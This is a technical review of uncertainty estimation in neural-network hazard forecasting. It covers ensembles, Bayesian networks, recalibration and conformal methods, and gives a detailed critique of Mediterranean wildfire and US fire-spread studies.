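They propose to define uncertainty as the loss a user expects from the best available action, and its reducible part as the expected reduction in that loss from specified new data. The fire service's standby crew costs €2,000 and prevents €40,000 of damage. With an average forecast of 4%, the service keeps the crew at home and expects to lose €1,600. If it could find out which of the five members is right, it would send the crew when that member's forecast was 10% and keep it at home otherwise, for an average expected loss of €1,200. Resolving the disagreement is therefore worth €400 to this service. It is worth nothing to a service whose crew costs €8,000, because that crew would stay at home whichever member was right.

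Young goes further and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. In one example, all the training data come from one region, while a hidden factor affects outcomes only in another. Knowing the factor would remove a forecaster's uncertainty about the second region, so the entropy split counts that uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of data from the first region reduces it. In a version where the outcome matches the factor 90% of the time, the epistemic term stays at 0.37 however many records arrive from the first region, but falls below 0.01 after ten observations from the second. Forecasts trained on Greek fire records have both kinds of uncertainty. Another ten ordinary summers of data would sharpen the forecasts for ordinary days but add little information about heat that Greece has not yet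 had.

In the same example, disagreement between ensemble members can understate epistemic uncertainty. Young trained eight small networks on a long stream of simulated problems of this kind. During training, their disagreement fell from 0.23 to 0.0004 because all eight learned the same hedged answer, while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.37. This setting differs from that of a deep ensemble trained on a single data set, but the result shows that agreement between members can come from good training and does not necessarily mean that epistemic uncertainty is low.

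The standard defence of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty predates these objections. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, compares a forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50% with one whose best estimate of 20% rests on hardly any data. A scheme that cannot tell these cases apart loses useful information. Young considers the reply that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some kind of data. Young thinks this reply works but gives up the usual definition, and many methods in use still rely on the assumption that more of the same data will reduce the uncertainty.

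Other defenders of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty accept that the boundary moves with the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), for example, still keeps both terms. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the split a decision about where to stop refining a model. This last view seems the most defensible for hazard forecasting, and the split still affects what a fire service does next. The service can do little about chance ignitions except keep crews in reserve, but if it is uncertain about fires in record heat, it can look for fire records from hotter countries.

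## Controlled tests on benchmark data

Theory does not settle how large an ensemble's spread should be or how reliable that spread is on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers study both questions on benchmark data, where they choose the training and test sets and how they differ. Most benchmarks consist of photographs, text or computed physical quantities, so their error rates do not apply to fires or floods, though the weaknesses found in these tests may also affect hazard forecasts.

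### Calibration under growing shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, including blur, noise and fog. They applied each kind of damage at five strengths, which let them increase the distribution shift step by step. They compared a deterministic network, the same network after recalibration on clean photographs, MC dropout, Bayesian networks with independent Gaussian weights, and ensembles of ten networks.

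All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage to the photographs increased, and good calibration on clean photographs did not predict good calibration on badly damaged ones. The recalibrated network did well on clean photographs but fell behind the ensemble on damaged ones. The ensemble did best overall, and five members were enough to get most of the benefit. The Bayesian networks were promising on small images but hard to train on larger problems.

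One of their tests resembles a hazard forecast more closely because the network predicted a yes-or-no event, whether a user would click on an advertisement. The researchers replaced a growing share of the network's inputs with random values. Ensembles had the best Brier scores until that share passed about 60%, after which MC dropout scored better. Under this shift, networks recalibrated on unshifted data had worse Brier scores than networks that were not recalibrated.

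Later work has upheld the ranking of methods, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that calibration deteriorates less under shift in recent image classifiers than in older ones. Hekler and colleagues found that recent classifiers are underconfident on ordinary images and that recalibrating them could worsen their calibration under severe shift. Recalibration removes the underconfidence that would otherwise partly offset the overconfidence caused by shift.

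### Cold posteriors and long Markov chains

When a Bayesian network disappoints, the fault may lie in the approximation or in the posterior itself. Wenzel and colleagues examined this in 2020 by sampling from altered posteriors of the form

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has $T$ below 1 and concentrates on the weights that fit best. In the earlier example with two possible networks, the posterior probabilities of 58% and 42% become 96% and 4% at $T = 0.1$. On photographs and film reviews, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than one conventionally trained network, while cold posteriors predicted better. This was a problem for Bayesian methods, because a cold posterior treats the evidence as stronger than it is.

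In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues returned to the reference method, running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training sets with 512 of Google's specialised chips. Few developers could afford this much computing. The long chains predicted better than deep ensembles at $T = 1$ and needed no cooling. The researchers traced most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images, which the usual likelihood does not describe correctly. They also used the chains to judge methods that need less computation, and found that deep ensembles came closer to the chains' predictions than Bayesian networks with independent Gaussian weights did.

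Under shift, however, the long chains were less accurate than a single ordinary network on many kinds of damaged photograph. In a follow-up the same year, Izmailov and other colleagues explained why. Some pixels, such as those in the corners of digit images, are zero in every training image, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood and their posterior is just the prior. If noise makes those pixels non-zero at test time, weights drawn at random from the prior affect the output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks these weights to zero, so the noise does no harm.

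A fire network could have the same problem. Suppose it trains on summer records in which snow depth is always zero, and a service then runs it in March. If the snow weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the snow input is 2, snow adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, to each sampled network's raw score. This raises a 4% forecast to about 12% on average, for no physical reason.

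Aitchison proposed another explanation for cold posteriors in 2021. Compilers of benchmark image sets kept only photographs whose labels several people agreed on, so each label carries more information than the likelihood assumes, and cooling makes up for this. Hazard records carry less information than the likelihood assumes. In the earlier example, where 100 neighbouring cell-days are worth only 10 independent ones, the correction is to reduce the weight of the evidence tenfold, which corresponds to a $T$ of about 10. Fan and colleagues instead reduced the weight of the complexity cost in their storm network, which has a cooling effect.

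### Recalibration on held-out data

Developers can also correct a model's outputs without changing its weights. They set aside some records, compare the model's forecasts for them with the outcomes, and fit a function that maps each forecast to a corrected one.

Temperature scaling divides the raw score $z$ by one fitted number $T$ before converting it to a probability. (This temperature has no connection with the one in a cold posterior.) For a yes-or-no event,

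$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}},$$

and the developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out records. A $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. That is reasonable for two equally common classes, but with rare events it raises nearly every forecast. With $T = 1.5$, a 0.1% forecast becomes 1%. One number cannot reduce overconfidence and keep the average forecast equal to the base rate. Platt scaling adds a second number to shift all the scores up or down, which makes it a better starting point for hazards.

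Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the error. It sorts the held-out forecasts and replaces them with observed frequencies, adjusted so that the frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Suppose forecasts of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, with 1,000 cases each, have observed frequencies of 0.5%, 4%, 3% and 12%. The frequency falls between the 3% and 5% forecasts, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 3.5%. This flexibility requires more events. If only six fires follow the highest forecasts, the corrected probability for those forecasts depends on those six fires.

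Conformal prediction gives ranges with guaranteed coverage. A developer who wants a 90% range for gusts could take 99 held-out days, sort the network's absolute errors on them, and use the 90th smallest as the half-width. If that error is 6 metres per second, a forecast of 25 becomes a range from 19 to 31. The guarantee holds for any network, provided that the held-out days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new day's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest.

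For yes-or-no events, the method gives a set of outcomes that should contain the true one. In the example where fires break out on 3% of district-days, giving the set "no fire" every day is right 97% of the time. This meets a 95% guarantee but is no use to the fire service. A separate guarantee for fires fixes the problem. In that example, 210 of the 300 fires fell on the 1,000 days that the better forecaster rated high-danger, so a service that accepts missing 30% of fires need include "fire" only on those days. The forecaster cannot tell the other 9,000 days apart, so a stricter guarantee would have to include "fire" on some or all of them.

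### Does an ensemble beat one recalibrated network?

Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of a single network's yes-or-no forecasts, so it can't help a fire service decide which district is in more danger. An ensemble can improve the ranking. Which method is better therefore depends on whether users need better probabilities or better rankings, and on how much computing the single network gets.

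In 2022, Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks on photographs, using many network designs and sizes. Ensembles and single networks with equal scores on ordinary test images also had similar scores on shifted images. Disagreement between ensemble members gave no extra protection against the shift, and a larger single network could match an ensemble. This qualifies the finding of Ovadia and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single networks of the same size as the members. Later experiments on house prices by Dern and colleagues also support Abe and colleagues' findings. With few hazard events to train on, though, making a network larger may not keep improving it.

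Developers can also improve an ensemble by tuning it as a whole. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this on photographs, molecules, a large table of forest-cover data and news articles, using ensembles of four or eight networks. When they chose the penalty on large weights by the ensemble's log loss, the best penalty was weaker than for a single network on three of the four tasks. The gains were small. The error rate fell from 19.2% to 18.5% on 4,110 molecules and from 3.31% to 3.16% on the forest-cover data, but the expected calibration error on the forest-cover data rose from 0.001 to 0.004.

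Stopping all members when the ensemble scored best worked more consistently. It lowered the ensemble's error rate and log loss on every task because the members trained for longer than they would have separately, although the individual members generally ended up with worse log loss and calibration. Temperature scaling afterwards brought no significant further benefit. Without joint stopping, scaling each member separately improved the members' calibration on the photograph task but worsened the ensemble's. Using one shared temperature helped on three tasks and hurt on the molecule task.

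Holding out 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best, since too little made the fitted temperature unstable and too much left less for training. In Mesogeos, 1% of the 25,722 fires would be about 257, which is enough to estimate the overall frequency to within about 6% but would leave few fires in any one region or season. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried giving each member its own held-out data, half of it shared with each neighbour, so that developers can still check members in pairs. This helped on the molecules and the forest-cover data when the held-out share was large.

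JUCAL, the two-number method of Heiss and colleagues, comes down to one formula. If $f_m$ is a member's raw score and $\bar f$ the average score, the new score is

$$f_m' = \frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}.$$

Here $c_1$ is the temperature and $c_2$ scales the disagreement. The five members that predicted 2%, 2%, 10%, 4% and 2% average 4%. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, that average rises to 7.2%, but in a cell where all five predict 4%, it stays at 4%. A single temperature applied to the average would give both cells the same probability.

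Heiss and colleagues tested this on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. They drew their ensembles from a pool of language models with 17 million to 770 million weights. Temperature scaling of the averaged forecast improved the log loss but rarely the other scores. JUCAL also improved the ranking, reducing the area above the ROC curve (roughly the share of pairs that the forecasts put in the wrong order) by up to 40%. On one task, five calibrated members trained on a tenth of the data beat the other methods' ensembles of 50 trained on all of it. The members came from different language models, so they probably disagreed in more useful ways than copies of one small network would. The calibration sets were also rather large.

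An ensemble usually has better log loss and ranking than one recalibrated network the size of a single ensemble member, and its lead tends to grow when the test data differ from the training data. The benchmarks show no dependable advantage over a recalibrated network with as many weights as the whole ensemble. A fire service that only needs calibrated probabilities in ordinary conditions could reasonably start with one good network and recalibrate it.

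### When the spread is the whole error bar

Whether an ensemble's spread can serve as an error bar depends on how random the outcome is. Farris and colleagues studied a problem with almost no randomness. Their networks predicted the energy of atomic structures, and the reference values came from a physics calculation that gives the same answer every time. Nearly all the error therefore comes from the networks, and disagreement among them could in principle account for it.

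The study compared an ensemble of five networks with two Bayesian networks, training on 6,330 titanium dioxide structures and again on 1,265. One Bayesian network had independent Gaussian weights, as in Bayes by Backprop, and the other, a radial network, let the weights vary together. The table shows averages over five training runs, with the calibration error measured on prediction intervals. The last column is the rank correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the actual error.

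| Training structures | Method | Mean error (meV per atom) | Log loss | Calibration error | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,330 | Independent Gaussian | 21 | −2.9 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 6,330 | Radial | 21 | −2.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 6,330 | Ensemble | 6 | −4.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,265 | Independent Gaussian | 54 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1,265 | Radial | 77 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1,265 | Ensemble | 35 | −3.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

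The ensemble had the lowest mean error and the best log loss with both amounts of data. Farris and colleagues conclude that it also had the lowest calibration error, but in their titanium dioxide results the radial network's was lower. With little data, the radial network had the best calibration error but a very poor log loss. Calibration error measures how often outcomes fall outside an interval, but not how far outside. Log loss also depends on the distance, and one error of ten predicted standard deviations adds 50 to it. Hazard forecasters should worry more about outcomes that fall far outside the interval than about how often outcomes fall outside it.

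On a second data set of 7,165 small organic molecules, the Bayesian networks had slightly lower root mean squared errors than the ensemble (13.3 and 13.0 against 15.2) but worse log loss. The ensemble predicted the titanium dioxide test set in 0.03 seconds, while the Bayesian networks took at least 0.64 seconds. The networks in the titanium dioxide tests had only 2,642 weights, so the comparison may not hold for larger networks.

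Forest biomass has much more scatter. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, Young and Keshav (2026) predicted biomass estimates made by a laser instrument on the International Space Station for patches of Colombian forest about 25 metres wide. They trained one ensemble of five networks on squared error and used only the spread between members as its uncertainty. In a second ensemble, each member also predicted a variance. They compared both with MC dropout and with a neural process, a network that uses nearby laser measurements when it makes a prediction. The table gives the share of outcomes within one, two and three predicted standard deviations of the prediction.

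| Method | One (should be 68.3%) | Two (95.4%) | Three (99.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, squared error | 41.8% | 69.8% | 82.3% |
| Ensemble, predicted variance | 71.4% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| MC dropout | 24.1% | 52.8% | 73.1% |
| Neural process | 79.1% | 94.1% | 98.0% |

If the errors followed a bell curve, a coverage of 41.8% would mean that the bands were a little over half as wide as they should be. The squared-error ensemble's bands reflected how much its members disagreed about the average biomass but left out the scatter of real patches around that average. Adding a predicted variance corrected most of the problem, and coverage then looked right at one standard deviation. But in the tails, which matter most to flood planners, 3.5% of outcomes still fell more than three standard deviations from the prediction, about 13 times the expected share.

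Wibbeke and colleagues compared calibration measures and considered the expected normalised calibration error one of the two most dependable. It sorts forecasts into bins by predicted uncertainty and compares the predicted with the actual error in each bin, much like a spread-skill ratio for each level of uncertainty. An earlier, smaller review preferred a different measure.

### Two estimates that move together

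Mucsányi and colleagues tested in 2024 whether methods that report separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties measure two different things. They ran a wide range of methods on a large photograph collection. To check the aleatoric estimates, they used images that several people had labelled, since people disagree more about ambiguous images. No method separated the two sources of uncertainty in practice. The two estimates usually ranked the images in nearly the same order.

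Some of this correlation is arithmetic. If the members' raw scores have the same standard deviation $s$ everywhere, the variance of their probabilities is approximately

$$s^2\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

which rises and falls with $p(1-p)$, the aleatoric part. A map of epistemic uncertainty for fires could therefore largely reproduce the map of fire probability. A fairer test would compare cells with the same predicted probability and check whether those with more disagreement have larger errors.

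Heiss and colleagues found that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were better separated when they compared whole data sets. With ten times as much training data, the epistemic uncertainty of their 50-member ensembles fell substantially on all six tasks, while the aleatoric uncertainty showed no systematic trend. Both findings can be true, because an estimate can change correctly with the amount of data on average and still not show which individual forecasts lack evidence.

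### Seasons and a changing climate

Each method assumes that something learned from past records still holds when the forecast is used. These assumptions are all harder to justify for hazard records.

| Method | What it assumes | How hazards strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | The same correction suits all forecasts, now and later | A correction fitted in August may be wrong in April |
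| Isotonic regression | Each raw forecast keeps the same event frequency | Drier vegetation can raise the frequency at every forecast level |
| Conformal prediction | Past and future cases are exchangeable | A warming trend makes the order of the years informative |
| JUCAL | Held-out and future cases come from the same distribution | Few held-out days resemble record heat |
| Bayesian network | The prior and likelihood are adequate, and the approximation is close | The likelihood usually treats neighbouring cells as independent |
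| Deep ensemble | Members disagree where they are likely to be wrong | All members learn from the same records and can miss the same change |

Seasonal changes can make uncertainty ranges unreliable even when the climate is stable. A 90% conformal range fitted to a whole year could cover 95% of outcomes in nine calm months and 75% in three stormy ones. It would average exactly 90% but fail more often in the stormy months, when people most need it. Developers can fit a separate correction for each season, though each would be based on fewer events, or scale the range by the ensemble's predicted uncertainty so that it widens on stormy days.

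A trend is harder to handle. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that widens the conformal ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. Its long-run coverage approaches the target even if conditions change. The method suits river levels or temperatures, which forecasters can check every day. Fires in one district may provide only a few outcomes a year, so the correction would lag far behind the change. The ranges could also still miss repeatedly during one exceptional week, because the guarantee covers only the long-run average.

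### What benchmarks cannot show about hazards

Blurring a photograph of a dog removes information but leaves the correct label unchanged, so a classifier should usually be less confident. In record heat, the weather data may be as accurate as ever, and the true probability of fire may be higher than on any day in the training records. If an ensemble's members disagree and average out to a moderate probability, that forecast would seem sensible for the blurred photograph but could badly understate the fire danger.

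The tests with damaged images also leave the relationship between inputs and outcomes unchanged, so none of them covers a change in that relationship. For example, if farmers abandon their fields and shrubs take over, the same temperature, wind and humidity can lead to more fires than before. If the network has no up-to-date vegetation data, its inputs still resemble its training data, so nothing in them would make the ensemble members disagree.

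Hazard test sets can contain many measurements but few independent events, so benchmark scores can seem better supported than they are. Young and Keshav divided the region in their biomass test into tiles and removed the training tiles next to the test tiles, because neighbouring patches of forest are alike and would have made the test too easy. Their Colombian region had 92 tiles with data, so a 15% test set held about 14 tiles, with some 22,000 laser measurements. Fires cluster in time as well as in space, so thousands of burned cells in a test set may come from only two or three heatwaves.

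## Retrospective tests on wildfires

Researchers can test a fire-forecasting network without waiting for new fires by training it on older records and comparing its forecasts for later seasons with the known outcomes. Kondylatos and colleagues ran the fullest such test of Bayesian networks and deep ensembles, using Mediterranean fires. Others have tested the same methods on maps of spreading fires in the United States, and they disagree about which is best.

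### The Mediterranean samples

Each sample in the Mediterranean test covers one square kilometre on one day. *Mesogeos* (Kondylatos, Prapas and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the data, counted a sample as a fire if one started there that day and eventually burned more than 30 hectares. For every fire, it included two non-fires with a matching mix of land cover, drawn from cells at least 62 kilometres from any fire that started on the same day. The 2025 study kept this design.

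According to the 2023 paper, the dataset has 25,722 samples, of which 8,574 are fires and 17,148 are non-fires. The 2025 study mistakenly gives 25,722 as the number of fires. The difference matters for recalibration, because holding back 1% of the fires would provide only 86. Both studies trained on data from 2006 to 2019, tuned their settings on 2020 and tested on 2021 and 2022, which contain 1,369 fires and 2,738 non-fires.

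All the networks in the 2025 study are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process the 45 days of weather one day at a time and keep a running summary. Kondylatos and colleagues trained a deterministic version, an ensemble of ten, a version with MC dropout and one with Bayes by Backprop. They then trained each of the four again with noisy logits, the method that adds random noise to the raw scores.

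Most of their scores concern yes-or-no calls, with "fire" as the call whenever the probability exceeds 50%. Precision is the share of fire calls that were right, and recall is the share of fires that the network called. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on the 50% threshold. Calling every sample a fire would give an F1 of 0.5 here, and a random ranking would give an AUPRC of about 0.33.

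| Method | Noisy logits | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUPRC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No | 0.784 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.031 |
| Deterministic | Yes | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.846 | 0.022 |
| MC dropout | No | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.023 |
| MC dropout | Yes | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.842 | 0.016 |
| Deep ensemble | No | 0.794 | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.852 | 0.019 |
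| Deep ensemble | Yes | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.854 | 0.022 |
| Bayes by Backprop | No | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Bayes by Backprop | Yes | 0.753 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.854 | 0.010 |

Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that Bayes by Backprop with noisy logits is the best of the eight. It has the highest F1 and the lowest calibration error, and it ties with the ensemble on AUPRC.

Converting the scores into counts makes the gain easier to judge. The deterministic network correctly predicted about 1,014 of the 1,369 fires and raised about 280 false alarms. The best Bayesian network correctly predicted about 1,123 fires but also raised about 368 false alarms. That is about 108 more fires and 89 more false alarms, and a fire service could get a similar trade-off from the deterministic network by lowering the threshold below 50%. The ensemble without noisy logits made the fewest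 mistakes of the three, with about 599 missed fires and false alarms combined, compared with about 615 for the best Bayesian network and 634 for the deterministic network.

### One run for each method

Kondylatos and colleagues report one set of scores per method, with no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. Two training runs of the same network can differ by a percentage point or two, so these scores alone can't establish whether a gap of 0.023 in F1 reflects a real difference between methods.

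The 2023 paper includes a deterministic LSTM trained and tested on the same years as the 2025 models, but with 30 days of weather instead of 45. Its F1 was 0.786 and its AUPRC 0.853, level with the best Bayesian network of 2025. It therefore outperformed the 2025 deterministic LSTM by as much as that Bayesian network did, so the 2025 baseline may simply have been weak.

Becker, Natel and Nowack (2026), in *Assessing and explaining temporal deep learning models for wildfire danger prediction*, used the same data but moved the test period over 15 rounds, each time training on 14 years, tuning on one and testing on the next two. Their LSTM had an average F1 of 0.805, and a Transformer, a network that compares all the days of a sequence directly, had 0.813. The seven deep network designs they tried ranged from 0.788 to 0.813, with no statistically significant differences among them. A random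 forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.753 and was significantly worse than every deep network.

These averages are not directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the test years differ and, in 14 of the 15 rounds, the training data include years after the test period, which a real forecaster never has. Still, if a complete change of design makes no detectable difference over 15 rounds, a gap of 0.023 in a single round is weak evidence for a change in training method.

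Becker and colleagues also found that their LSTM stopped improving after about 15 days of input and then got worse, while the Transformer kept improving up to about 25 days. A 45-day window may therefore have hurt the performance of all the LSTMs in the 2025 study. Becker and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results are not evidence for or against the 2025 calibration result.

### Calibration on an artificial mix

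The calibration result is better supported than the F1 result. With 4,107 test samples in five bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected calibration error of about 0.01, because the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance. The two Bayes by Backprop networks, at 0.012 and 0.010, are about as well calibrated as this test can detect, and the difference between them is too small to show which is better. The deterministic network, at 0.031, is clearly worse.

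The study omits an obvious and simple baseline, the deterministic network with temperature scaling. This method corrects overconfidence like that network's, and the 2,262 samples from 2020 were available for fitting it. Kondylatos and colleagues correctly point out that their Bayesian networks achieved good calibration without any such correction, but a fire service choosing a method would want to know whether the corrected deterministic network does as well.

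The calibration error itself is also open to doubt because it is based on the probability of the more likely outcome. Errors that push all the fire probabilities in one direction can therefore cancel out, and the weighted training loss causes this kind of error. In the 2023 version, each fire is weighted by the logarithm of its burned area, and each non-fire gets the weight of the smallest fire. With areas in hectares, a fire of 3,000 hectares counts about 2.4 times as much as a non-fire. If a third of the samples under given conditions were fires of that size, the predicted fire probability that minimizes this loss would be 54%, not 33%.

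The number of samples classified as fires is consistent with such a tilt, at least for one network. Bayes by Backprop with noisy logits classified about 1,491 samples as fires, when 1,369 were. The deterministic network, trained with the same weights, classified only about 1,294 as fires, so the weights alone do not explain the excess. A reliability diagram of fire probability against fire frequency would have shown whether the forecasts were tilted, but the published diagrams plot confidence against accuracy.

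The choice of non-fires makes the task easier than the one a fire service faces. The designers left out the cells within 62 kilometres of a fire, about 12,000 in all, because on a dangerous day many of them are as hot and dry as the cell that burned, and labelling them "low danger" would be wrong. But a duty officer on such a day already knows that the region is dangerous and wants to know where in it to put the crews, and the test has no samples for that question. Because a third of the samples are fires, the predicted probabilities are also not real fire frequencies, and "calibrated" here means calibrated on this mix of samples.

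### Do the uncertainties find the errors?

Kondylatos and colleagues ran the discard test on total uncertainty, in steps of 10%. The average loss fell at every step for the ensemble, MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop. With noisy logits, removing the most uncertain 20% lowered the loss by 0.33 for Bayes by Backprop, 0.31 for the ensemble and 0.26 for MC dropout. Without noisy logits, the reductions were 0.29, 0.34 and 0.23, so here too a modelling choice changes the order of the first two. For the deterministic network with noisy logits, the loss fell at first and then rose slightly.

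The loss fell by a suspiciously large amount, about 0.15 per step on average, or 1.35 over nine steps. A constant forecast of one third would have an ordinary log loss of only 0.64 on these samples, so the test must have used the loss weighted by burned area, in which a missed large fire counts several times as much as a false alarm. The same networks gave fires higher uncertainty than non-fires, so each step removed a disproportionate number of fires. The weighted loss would then fall partly because these heavily weighted samples were gone, whether or not the network had been wrong about them.

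Kondylatos and colleagues repeated the test with F1, which has no such weights. For Bayes by Backprop, removing the most uncertain 20% of forecasts raised F1 by 7.5 points, and removing 60% raised it to 0.936. Beyond that, the scores of the Bayesian networks and the ensemble dropped steeply because few fires remained. This test is more convincing, but it doesn't show whether a fire service could set aside a fifth of its forecasts, which would include many of the fires.

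A third check measures how often a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a right one when one of each is picked at random. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for detecting errors, and it would be 0.5 if the uncertainties were useless. With and without noisy logits, respectively, Bayes by Backprop scored 0.809 and 0.781, the ensemble 0.785 and 0.794, and MC dropout 0.716 and 0.723. Noisy logits alone scored 0.658. MC dropout did especially badly on the fires, where its uncertainty was about the same for right and wrong predictions.

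These checks omit the simplest way to find errors, which is to rank the samples by how close their forecasts are to 50%. If a network is calibrated and predicts fire above 50%, its chance of being wrong on a forecast of $p$ is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so a forecast of 55% is wrong 45% of the time and a forecast of 95% is wrong 5% of the time. This ranking would thus find many errors without weight samples or an ensemble. Kondylatos and colleagues did not try it with their deterministic network, so the 0.809 can be compared only with 0.5 and with the other elaborate methods. I suspect that most of the 0.809 comes from the probability alone, but the study's results are not enough to confirm this.

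### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can reveal uncertainty only where its members differ, so it can miss an error they all share. Two large fires that broke out about 23 kilometres apart in the Spanish province of Zamora in the summer of 2022 illustrate the problem. Becker and colleagues' Transformer predicted the July fire, which followed a heatwave, but gave the June fire, which lightning reportedly started, a probability of only 0.19. When they retrained the network without daytime land surface temperature as an input, the June probability rose to 0.52, though part of that increase may come from the retraining itself. Ten networks that all relied on the same temperature reading could have agreed on a probability near 0.19, and their small spread would have suggested little uncertainty.

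In the same study, the Transformer's F1 was about 0.84 within 100 kilometres of a coast, where about 73% of the fires lay, and 0.62 inland. Training separate networks for the two regions on equal numbers of fires narrowed the gap but did not close it. A single calibration error for the whole Mediterranean could hide a similar difference, and nobody has published separate calibration errors for the coast and the interior on these data.

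Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada*, criticise the 2025 study for not examining where and when its uncertainty is high. They mapped their own network's uncertainty over western Canada in the record seasons of 2023 and 2024. It varied by season and region and was higher where the predictions were ambiguous. The link with ambiguity largely follows from their use of entropy to measure uncertainty, because entropy is largest for a forecast of 50%. Their F1 of 0.90 is higher than any Mediterranean score, but the region, inputs and samples differ.

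### Two uncertainties that rise together

Kondylatos and colleagues also asked whether their epistemic and aleatoric estimates carry different information. Across all test samples, the rank correlation between the two was 0.91 for Bayes by Backprop, 0.77 for the ensemble and 0.74 for MC dropout. Mucsányi's tests on photographs had also found the two estimates to be strongly correlated.

They then recalculated the correlation on parts of the data, but the paper is inconsistent about which parts. They write that they progressively removed the samples with the highest total uncertainty. The rows of the results are labelled "> 75th" percentile and similar, which suggests that they instead kept those samples and removed the rest.

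| Samples | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Bayes by Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.912 |
| "> 25th" | 0.387 | 0.458 | 0.800 |
| "> 50th" | 0.238 | −0.047 | 0.464 |
| "> 75th" | 0.380 | −0.635 | −0.555 |

The last row probably covers the 25% of samples with the highest uncertainty. If it covered the 75% with the lowest, Bayes by Backprop would have a correlation of −0.555 on those samples and 0.912 on the full data, which is implausible. Reading the row as the most uncertain quarter also fits the paper's conclusion that the two estimates are redundant in easy cases and complementary in hard ones.

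The conclusion is still doubtful, because selecting samples by their total uncertainty tends to make its two parts negatively correlated. Suppose all the samples in the top quarter have a total of 0.20. One with an aleatoric part of 0.15 then has an epistemic part of 0.05, and one with 0.12 has 0.08. The correlation is perfectly negative even if neither part contains any useful information about the fire. To show that the estimates complement each other, the researchers would have to demonstrate that each one helps predict errors once the other is known.

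### One to ten days ahead

Kondylatos and colleagues trained a separate Bayes by Backprop network for each lead time from one to ten days. Each network's input is 45 days of records ending that many days before the target day, with no weather forecast. The AUPRC was only 8% lower for the ten-day network than for the one-day network. Much of the skill must therefore come from slowly changing or fixed conditions, such as season, drought, vegetation and location, and only a little from the weather of the last few days.

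Average aleatoric uncertainty rose steadily with lead time, while epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The rise makes sense because older weather data are less informative about the target day. Stable epistemic uncertainty is also expected, because all ten networks were trained on the same fires and the same number of records. It does not mean that a ten-day forecast is as reliable as a one-day forecast in unfamiliar weather.

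The study ends with two maps. The network predicted high danger with low uncertainty before the August 2021 fire on the Greek island of Evia, which burned about 50,000 hectares. Before a fire of 868 hectares near Madrid in July 2022, it predicted fairly low danger with high uncertainty. The authors suggest that this combination should prompt extra caution, but two chosen fires can't show how often that advice would help. Measuring that would require finding what share of all cells with low danger and high uncertainty burned.

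### Maps of spreading fires

Once a fire is burning, the task is to predict which neighbouring cells will burn next, rather than whether a cell will ignite. *Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (Chakravarty, 2025) compared the three methods on this task. The WildfireSpreadTS dataset covers 607 fires in the western United States from 2018 to 2021, on a grid of 375-metre pixels. The network uses five days of satellite images to predict the next day's fire map. It has about a million weights, ten times as many as the Mediterranean LSTM.

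| Method | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.536 | 0.294 | 0.805 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.525 | 0.283 | 0.794 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.512 | 0.265 | 0.731 |
| 50% for every pixel | 0.5 at most | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The first three rows are averages over 12 splits of the data, and the last row is simple arithmetic. The ensemble has the best scores of the three networks, and Chakravarty concludes that it has the strongest calibration. But all three score worse than a forecaster who gives every pixel a 50% chance. A calibration error above 0.5 means that the stated probabilities were wrong by more than 50 percentage points on average.

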